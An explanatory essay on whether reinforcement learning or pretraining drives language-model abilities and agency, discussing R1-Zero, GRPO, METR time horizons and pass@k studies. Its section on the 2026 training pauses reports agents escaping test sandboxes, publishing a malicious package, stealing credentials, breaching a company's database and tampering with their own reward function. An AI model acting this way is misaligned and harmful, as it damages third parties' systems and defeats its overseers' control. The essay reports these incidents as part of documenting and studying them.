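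In Minecraft, designers dealt with the same problem by rewarding intermediate steps. A similar reward for each correct token would make the language problem easy. A network that guessed at random would find each token after an average of 50,000 tries, and the whole answer after about a million. But rewarding each token requires a correct answer that has already been written down. Text supplies such answers in enormous quantities, and training a network to match them token by token is essentially pretraining.

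This calculation is a strong argument against training a network without pretraining to produce human language if it gets no reward until it gives a complete answer. It does not rule out RL leading to language in another way. Agents living together in a rich world might start with simple signals that were immediately useful and gradually build on them, as our ancestors presumably did. The resulting language would be their own, so they would still need to learn human language.

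### What "zero" means in later systems

Several later systems take their names or methods from AlphaZero but start from a pretrained model. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a program can check. It combines AlphaZero's RL algorithm with a pretrained language model. In Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, a model invents its own coding problems and solves them, and a program runs the code to check the results. The RL stage needs no problems written by people, but the model is a version of Qwen2.5, which was already pretrained on a large body of text. The "zero" in DeepSeek's R1-Zero means that the pretrained model had no fine-tuning examples before RL.

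In all three, the designers removed human examples from a late stage of training and kept the pretraining. This is what one would expect if early success in language is as rare as the calculation suggests. It doesn't separately prove that pretraining is necessary, because the designers had pretrained models available and little reason not to use them.

### Silver and Sutton since 2025

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton published the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, which would eventually far outweigh the human data behind today's systems. These agents would use world models and keep learning for months or years. The predictions are compatible with pretraining, since a network could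 start from human text and still get most of its later improvement from experience.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting something stricter. He left DeepMind to found it in London, aiming to create an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company, summarise the design as "No pre-training. No imitation". The system, which Silver calls a superlearner, is meant to discover everything for itself, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. In an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he said that he expects attempts to reach superintelligence through language models to fail, mainly because these models are built on human knowledge, which he thinks limits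 how far they can go.

The company has the resources for a serious attempt. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). It is due to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on Google's cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Kahn's September 2026 article covers the company's funding and staff but mentions no technical results.

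Three of the six people who joined that month had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the program that mastered StarCraft II. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was also among the first to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. AlphaStar was one of the great successes of RL, but as Baker and colleagues point out, it drew on a large collection of recorded human games.

Sutton has set up Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. He calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants to rework them thoroughly (The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). He also argues that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. This objection is weaker where a program can check the output, as in mathematics and code. Sutton estimates that language is about a quarter of intelligence, which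 fits with these plans, since most of what he wants to build has little to do with language.

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of a talk by Sutton, describes his design for a form of RL with a world model in which every part of the agent keeps learning throughout its life. The agent learns a separate learning rate for each weight in its network and continually forms new abstractions. One obstacle is the forgetting that stopped VPT's progress when Baker and colleagues removed the penalty. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "totally curable" with an algorithm he helped develop.

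The two men seem to disagree about where an agent's experience should come from. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which implies a simulated environment. Sutton and Javed argue that the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep correcting the approximation. Sutton also considers synthetic data a big mistake. A simulator is fast and safe, and its designers can arrange tasks from easy to hard, but an agent may learn only what they thought to include. An agent learning in the real world doesn't have that limit, but it can't play millions of games in a day, and some of its mistakes will do damage.

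Sutton has at times been more cautious about language models than his plans suggest. In May 2026, MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported on a lecture in which he revisited his essay "The Bitter Lesson". The essay argues that general methods that use more and more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He said language models both support and contradict this argument, because they use enormous amounts of computing power but depend on what people have written. On whether another approach would overtake them, he said, "We just have to see".

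### Has anyone properly tried the conjecture?

Supporters of the RL-agent conjecture can reply that nobody has tested it fairly, and they have a good case as far as computing power goes. Each DreamerV3 agent in Minecraft used one GPU for nine days, and even VPT's RL run used only 80 GPUs for six days. Developers train leading language models on many thousands of GPUs for months. None of these experiments with RL from random weights used comparable computing power, so their failures are little evidence of what RL could achieve with it.

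Several teams also began using human data when they moved to larger games, as in AlphaStar, VPT and Dreamer 4. This is good evidence that starting with human data is easier, but not that learning without it is impossible, because a team that can download thousands of hours of play has little reason to spend years working out how to do without them.

But the reply is much less convincing if a fair trial only means more computing power, because no realistic increase would turn one chance in 10⁹⁴ into regular success. The agent would need an environment where a beginner can succeed and each success makes a slightly harder one likely. Go has this property because of self-play, and designers gave it to XLand and, through the milestones, to Minecraft. If people have to design such an environment for every important skill, much human knowledge will enter through the environment instead of the training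 data, and it will be hard to say that the agent discovered everything for itself.

Ineffable can run a much better test than any so far. Success would be most convincing in fields where nobody had arranged the steps. If the company instead started adding human data, as the Dreamer researchers did, this would suggest that even the people most committed to avoiding pretraining had found it too useful to do without.

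## Agency before and after reasoning training

Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that prediction gives no principle for selecting actions. Researchers could soon test this, because they connected language models to games, shops and websites without first training them with RL to act there. These early agents did better on short tasks than the argument implies, but they failed most long ones. Agents since trained with RL can pursue one goal for many hours, although RL is not the only change.

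### How a predictor can act

A language model produces only text, so a program has to turn some of that text into actions. The program writes the goal and a list of permitted commands into the prompt. When the model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

A base model can take part in this loop because, as Gwern argued, it has learned from human writing to imitate people who pursue goals. In a record of someone repairing a computer, for example, the likely next line after an error message is a sensible attempt to fix the error, so a model that predicts the next line will tend to produce such an attempt.

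In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues (2022) tested such an agent using Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with no training beyond pretraining. Their prompts contained one or two solved examples, in which short written thoughts alternated with actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a player might have to find a mug, wash it and put it in the coffee machine. PaLM completed 71% of the games with its best prompts, and 45% when the examples left out the thoughts. An earlier system, trained to imitate about 100,000 expert games for each type of chore, completed 37%. In a simulated online shop, PaLM bought a product that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 29% for a smaller system trained by imitation and RL, and 60% for human experts.

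These results contradict the strongest reading of "Reward is enough", because PaLM had never been trained with rewards and still chose actions well enough to beat systems built for the task. But the prompt supplied the goal and showed how to solve a similar problem, and both environments allowed only a few kinds of action.

### Agents built on GPT-4

AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, gave the model much more freedom. The user typed in a broad aim, such as researching a market, and GPT-4 broke it into subgoals, chose commands and criticised its own plans while the program ran in a loop. AutoGPT attracted a great deal of interest, but users soon found that it tended to repeat steps or take irrelevant ones.

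Formal tests gave similar results. *WebArena* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) set agents 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of them, compared with 78% for people. A year later, *τ-bench* tested agents as customer-service staff who had to follow a company's rules while talking to a simulated customer. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, succeeded in fewer than half the tasks. It succeeded in all of eight attempts at the same retail task less than 25% of the time.

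Developers had already trained GPT-4 and its competitors with human feedback, and some of the models' ability to follow instructions came from that training. Their successes are therefore weaker evidence than PaLM's of what prediction alone can teach. But OpenAI reported that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before human-feedback training and 74.0% after it. Human feedback seems to have changed the model's behavior much more than its knowledge.

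Small error rates explain much of the failure on long tasks. Suppose an agent chooses well at 95% of steps and cannot recover from a mistake. It will complete 60% of 10-step tasks (0.95¹⁰), but only 8% of 50-step tasks. At 99%, the figures are 90% and 61%. Real agents can often recover, but pretraining prepares them poorly for it. Pretraining doesn't include the consequences of the network's own choices, so a strange mistake puts it in a situation that few of its training documents resemble. An agent that has just deleted the wrong file may carry on as if the file were still there, because most records of similar work continue that way.

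### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI said that o1's accuracy rose with more RL and with more time to think about each problem. But it published few details, and nobody outside the company knows how much pretraining the two models shared.

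DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a much better test, because the company described how it went from base model to finished model with nothing but RL in between. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published the fullest account in *Nature*. They started from DeepSeek-V3 Base and repeated this cycle:

1. Take 32 questions and put each into a template that asks for the reasoning first and then the answer. The template says nothing about how to reason.
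2. Have the model write 16 answers to each question, or 512 in all.
3. Score every answer with an automatic checker. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags.
4. Compare each answer with the other 15 to the same question, and adjust the parameters to make the better ones more likely.

The last step uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It turns the reward rᵢ of each answer into an advantage Aᵢ:

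Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

The mean serves as the baseline b in the basic policy-gradient update. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 get the same format reward, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

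GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer, and it subtracts a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. The company replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 cycles, so this penalty did much less to keep the model close to its pretrained behaviour than the one in the Minecraft experiment.

Over 10,400 training cycles, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), had reported a final accuracy of 71.0%. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each question many times and only its most common answer is scored.

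An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing explains almost none of the base model's 15.6% accuracy. That accuracy also gives RL early successes to reinforce, which a network without pretraining lacks. If the model had a 15.6% chance on every question, at least one of 16 answers to a question would be right 93% of the time (1 − 0.844¹⁶).

During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues attribute this entirely to the model's own adaptation, but a change in the length limit may also have contributed. Both length and accuracy jumped after 8,200 training steps, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another cause. In its usual form, GRPO divides the update for each answer by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer receives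 a weaker correction per token than a short one. Some of the extra length may therefore come from the algorithm, without helping the model to reason.

R1-Zero's answers also changed in content, increasingly going back over earlier steps and trying other approaches. At one point in training, the use of "wait" in such passages rose suddenly. In the example DeepSeek published, an intermediate version of the model starts squaring both sides of an equation, stops, writes "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", and begins again. Training didn't reward self-checking directly, but the model did more of it while earning reward for right answers, much as the reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts.

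However, Liu and colleagues gave mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3 Base, the model R1-Zero started from, and found that it already wrote such self-checks before any RL. Other base models did the same. R1-Zero therefore shows most clearly that reward can make a useful habit much more frequent, whether or not it can create a new one.

Self-checking is relevant to agency because an agent needs to notice when something has gone wrong and try something else. But R1-Zero practised it only on its own text. Guo and colleagues write that even R1, its more polished successor, could not use a search engine or a calculator. R1-Zero had become very good at one kind of task, but it obeyed only 46.6% of the prompts in IF-Eval, a test of explicit instructions such as how long an answer should be. R1 obeyed 83.3%.

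### From single answers to tool use

OpenAI added tool use to its reasoning models in April 2025 with o3 and o4-mini. VentureBeat reported that these models could search the web, run code and analyse files within a single task.

Suppose a developer is training a model to repair programs. The model opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and changes something else. When the model stops, an automated check tests whether the repair works. The training update then makes every action in a successful attempt more likely. It usually excludes the tools' output, since the model did not write it.

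The model now learns from situations its own actions created, including ones that followed its mistakes. If it deletes the wrong file but restores the file in time to finish the job, RL strengthens the recovery. It also strengthens the deletion, because both were part of a successful attempt. This unwanted effect averages out over many attempts, since attempts without the deletion succeed more often.

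Reasoning RL on its own did not make R1 a good software agent. Software engineering attempts take much longer to score than mathematics answers, and Guo and colleagues say this kept them from applying large-scale RL to software engineering. As a result, they say, R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model.

By 2026 developers had put training for agents into the standard sequence. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a discussion between Lambert and a former colleague, summarises several of the published recipes. The one for MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in January 2026, has three stages after pretraining:

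- Xiaomi fine-tunes the model on example answers. Timbers observes that in recipes since R1, the main purpose of this stage has been to prepare the model for RL.
- It trains about six specialist models, each on its own field. Each specialist goes through fine-tuning and then RL.
- It combines the specialists' skills in a single model, the student. The student attempts tasks itself, and at every token the training moves its probabilities towards those of the specialist in that field.

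The last stage minimises a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

D = Σ p_student(x) log [p_student(x) / p_teacher(x)]

The sum runs over every possible next token x. Suppose that after changing a file, the student assigns a probability of 0.8 to declaring the job finished and 0.2 to running the tests, while the specialist assigns 0.1 and 0.9. D is then about 1.36, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the specialist's. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas ordinary RL might give it one number for the whole task.

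Interconnects gives two reasons for training the specialists separately. A single RL run on mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually improves one skill while making another worse, and separate teams can work on separate models. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra use more than ten specialists. GLM-5 instead follows fine-tuning with reasoning RL, agentic RL and general RL, in that order.

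Recipes like Xiaomi's make it harder to divide the credit between prediction and reward. The student acts and sees the results, as in RL, but in the last stage it learns by matching a teacher, as in imitation. Much of what it copies is behaviour the teacher learned from reward.

### Longer tasks

The broadest measure of progress in agents comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates give these values:

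| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years, which is about eight doublings, or one every four to five months. These figures are approximate. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and the first three rows predate that correction. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because its set contains too few tasks of that length. A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a person for 12 hours, since it fails half of such tasks, and most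 real work has less clear instructions and no automatic test of success.

The horizon has grown faster since reasoning RL arrived in 2024. METR's January 2026 figures put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly 196 days over the whole period since 2019. This fits the view that RL made the difference, but developers also trained larger models, selected better data, added midtraining on code and worked reasoning, and improved the software that connects a model to its tools. The horizon was also growing before reasoning RL, from a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, mostly through larger-scale pretraining. METR compares finished products, so its figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

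### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Experiments that take one model, apply RL and test it again on the same tasks are much more informative. DeepSeek's development of R1 provides two such comparisons. Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Version | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | Aider-Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 39.6% |
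| Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 25.6% | 44.6% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on broader data | 78.1% | 78.1% | 44.8% | 45.6% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 53.3% | 49.2% |

In Aider-Polyglot, the model edits code in several programming languages and gets a second try after seeing which tests failed. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs from public software projects. The two RL stages raised the SWE-bench score by 5.0 and 3.6 points, while the fine-tuning between them added only 1.0. On Aider-Polyglot, fine-tuning added 19.2 points, slightly more than the first RL stage. But some of the fine-tuning data consisted of answers from Dev2, so part of that gain may come from RL.

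Neither test provides much evidence about independent action. For SWE-bench, DeepSeek used Agentless, a program that leads the model through a fixed sequence of finding the bug, writing a fix and checking it, so the model didn't have to decide what to do next.

Golubev and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent chose its own commands and worked through many rounds of feedback. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, and first fine-tuned it on its own successful attempts so that it would not fail just because the tools were unfamiliar. It then solved 20% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. After RL, it solved 39%. The model's size and pretraining were the same in both tests, so a larger or better base model cannot explain the gain.

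DeepSWE, a project by the Agentica research group and Together AI, found an improvement of the same size in a model that had already been through reasoning RL. Qwen3-32B went from 23% to 42% on the same benchmark after 200 RL updates on software tasks, with no fine-tuning in between. This supports the impression from R1 that learning to reason and learning to act are partly separate, and that learning to act needs its own practice.

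*WebRL* (2024) extended the evidence to websites. A small Llama model completed 4.8% of a set of web tasks before training and 42.4% after, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4-Turbo. Some of that gain came from copying demonstrations before the RL began, so RL accounts for only part of the increase.

These experiments are good evidence that RL makes agents considerably more reliable. They also support a weaker version of Silver and colleagues' claim, that prediction leaves an agent choosing much worse actions than it could. They are poorer evidence about general agency, because each team tested its agent on the kind of task it had trained on. All three teams also started from chat models that had already had some training after pretraining. A better test would compare a pure base model with the same model after RL, across many kinds of agent task.

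### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic found four incidents involving four Claude models. In each, a testing partner had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but had left the internet connected by mistake.

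The worst incident shows how persistent these agents had become. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a target machine, and decided to do so by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Registration required an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In 2022 janus had expected a pretrained model to pursue a goal only while the text made that the likely continuation. Mythos 5 kept pursuing its goal despite repeated obstacles, and largely disregarded signs that it was attacking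 real systems.

Both companies then paused some of their RL. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 18 August that the company had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed on 31 August that the company had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem. Redwood Research, an outside group that examined the OpenAI case, described the behaviour as seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme.

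The companies had reason to pause RL training even if the models had learned all their harmful behavior elsewhere. OpenAI had considered RL runs and internal use of its models the riskiest kinds of work because they can combine a capable model with tools and network access. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its training environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

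Anthropic also tested the cause more directly by training a large Claude model with RL on 80 environments in which it could earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic then put the model into simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure, attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company, and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the experiment compares one model before and after RL, it is strong evidence that rewarding an agent for cheating can lead it to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task.

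It doesn't prove that this happened in the real incidents. Anthropic had spent months removing such environments, and says it does not consider cheating in training the sole cause. The company found no single root cause, but its later assessment traced part of the problem to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found examples of this in its RL runs. If the rewards were encouraging it, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it did not. Adding environments designed to teach good conduct made biased reasoning rarer, so RL can also reduce such behaviour.

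OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Eleven days later, on 1 October, it resumed RL and the internal use of its leading models together, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. It also barred internet access during the training of these models (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Stopping evaluations and internal use as well suggests that OpenAI did not see RL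 as the only danger. All of these activities involved a capable model with tools that might reach the outside world.

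## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or draws out existing ones

Golubev and colleagues' software agent solved 20% of its test problems before RL and 39% after. A gain like this may mean that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or that it became reliable at solving problems it used to solve only occasionally, which researchers call elicitation. If RL mainly elicits abilities, then most of them came from learning to predict the pretraining data, which largely determines what the finished model can do. If RL also creates abilities, a model that acts can go well beyond its data, as Silver and colleagues claimed.

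### Counting what a model can reach

Researchers usually try to separate the two explanations by giving the model many attempts at each problem. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the expected value for that problem is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. RL raises its success on A to 90% but lowers its success on B to 0%, perhaps because the approach that works for A fails on B.

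| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, pass@1 | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| RL model, pass@1 | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Base model, pass@256 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| RL model, pass@256 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With one attempt, the RL model is far ahead. The base model takes the lead at 21 attempts, when it averages 50.3%, and solves nearly everything at 256. RL has made this model much more useful, since people usually want one answer and can't tell which of 256 is right. But it has also reduced the range of problems the model can solve at all.

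Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Researchers therefore check the reasoning in some of the correct answers, or use programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

### Evidence that RL draws out existing abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that in real models too, the RL version is better with one attempt, but the base model catches up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtakes it. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, with the same models after reasoning RL. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems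 than its RL version at 128 attempts. They saw the same pattern in programming and in problems with images.

Guessing explains little of the base model's success on problems it rarely solves. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model solved 25 problems in some of its attempts, but in less than 5% of them. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. Among the hardest AIME problems it solved, they found one for five out of six, leaving out one ambiguous case.

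As training continued in one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. With each, the RL model's single-attempt accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. RL therefore seems to draw on abilities from pretraining, and to use them rather inefficiently.

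Distillation, which trains a model to predict a stronger model's outputs, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's written solutions, and it outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. This shows that a small model can learn new reasoning from good examples, but not where the reasoning in those examples came from. The result could support the pretraining-first view because distillation is learning by prediction, but R1 had learned to write such solutions partly through RL on a much more capable base model.

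*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined a small Qwen model's internal activity at 13 points during RL. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. RL mostly strengthened features linked to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. It weakened features linked to what the problem was about, such as its objects and units.

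Du and colleagues then strengthened the same features artificially in the base model, without RL. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% that RL had achieved. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so this short RL run had mainly taught the model to present answers in a way the checker could read. When they continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a real but modest improvement in reasoning.

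They also collected 29 GSM8K problems that a second Qwen model answered incorrectly before RL and correctly after it. The base model solved 78% of them within 8 samples and all 29 within 64. This is clear evidence that RL drew out existing abilities, but the problems were easy for the base model. Its average success rate on them was 23.5% per sample, so it would have been surprising if many had remained unsolved after 64 attempts.

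If RL only makes a model's likely answers likelier, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a method that favours answers that are already likely under the base model. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This can favour a first step that leads to one likely answer over a first step that leads to several less likely ones. Suppose a model has four possible answers. One starts with step X and has a probability of 40%, and the other three start with step Y and have a probability of 20% each. An ordinary sample starts with Y 60% of the time. With α = 2, the weight of X is 0.4² = 0.16 and the weight of Y is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so X becomes the likelier start. Squaring only the probabilities of the first steps would give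 0.16 for X and 0.36 for Y, which makes Y even more dominant.

Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. The method keeps one of the two versions, using a rule based on their probabilities, and repeats these steps many times. It doesn't use a checker or examples, but it takes considerably more computing power for each answer.

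Karan and Du tested two Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. They report that the method nearly matched RL on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and sometimes beat it on programming and general questions. The mathematics result is more informative because the RL models had trained on mathematics. Beating them at programming shows only that RL on one subject may not help much with another. The base model's probabilities evidently contain a lot of information about which solutions are right, and a method with no reward can use it.

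### Rewards decided by coin toss

Some surprising evidence that RL draws out existing abilities comes from training with random rewards. A random reward is as likely to reinforce a wrong answer as a right one, so it can't teach a model any mathematics. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), in its review of the debate, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

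Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- The algorithm's limit on how much one update can change an answer's probability, known as clipping, may favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason by writing out code, which helps it with mathematics.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push Qwen towards retrieving stored answers instead of reasoning.
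- Any sufficiently strong model may benefit. On this account the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and models from other families improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares clipped training under random rewards to a process that mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

A later experiment suggests that Qwen is not a special case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on questions made up of random tokens. Each question came after an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning. There was no problem to solve, but the model's accuracy on a real test rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The gain depended on keeping the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

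The OLMo model can only have been using abilities that it had before, so a rise in a benchmark score after RL, even one of nearly 50 points, is weak evidence of new ability. Correct rewards can still do more than random ones, since only correct rewards gave Qwen stable gains on a benchmark free of leaked problems.

### Evidence that RL creates new ones

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create abilities comes from problems that pretraining could not have covered. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles, such as accepting only robots whose tape contains the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. They also invented a programming language for the game, so the pretraining data contained no programs in that language.

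Sun and colleagues used a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which had already had some training after pretraining. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. They then tried RL in three ways:

- Reward only for a program that passed every test: the model made no progress, because no attempt ever succeeded.
- Partial credit for the share of tests passed: the model improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, still almost never passing every test.
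- Partial credit first, then reward only for passing every test: for about 450 updates the model passed less than 1% of the time. Then it suddenly found a strategy that worked, and by the end of training it solved every test puzzle.

A rise from 0% to 100% is hard to describe as elicitation. The base model could still have had a small chance of success, since 12,800 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 4,000. But the first of the three runs suggests that the true rate was much lower, because each update sampled 768 programs and there were still no successes for RL to reinforce.

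Prediction contributed a great deal here too, because the model could already program and follow unfamiliar rules, and it needed both abilities to earn partial credit. People also had to supply the partial credit, much as they supplied rewards for logs and planks in the Minecraft experiments.

To test how far new skills transfer, Sun and colleagues used RL to train models to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving container. The models did fairly well on harder versions and on combinations of movements they had practised separately. They did much worse when a problem required a different kind of idea, such as recognising a starting position from which the motion repeats exactly.

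ProRL, an earlier project, ran RL for longer than usual. According to Sun and colleagues, it extended a model's range on two-dimensional letter puzzles that the starting model did badly on. They consider such results hard to interpret because the training mixed many kinds of task, so nobody can easily tell which ones taught the new strategy.

Other researchers have looked for new abilities in combinations of old ones. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues used imitation to teach a model two functions, f and g, without showing it f(g(x)), the result of applying g and then f. RL then taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. This achievement is less modest than it sounds, because most new abilities are in some sense combinations of old ones, just as a new proof consists of familiar steps.

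### The conditions for a real gain

These findings seem to conflict partly because nobody outside the developers knows what the models were pretrained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* avoids this problem by training small models (100 million parameters) entirely on artificial word problems. It sets each problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations required, and counts an answer as correct only if every step and the result are right.

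Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran RL on problems of different difficulty and compared pass@128 before and after:

- On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128.
- On harder test problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model could still occasionally solve those.
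- When the training problems were much easier or much harder than this, the gains disappeared.

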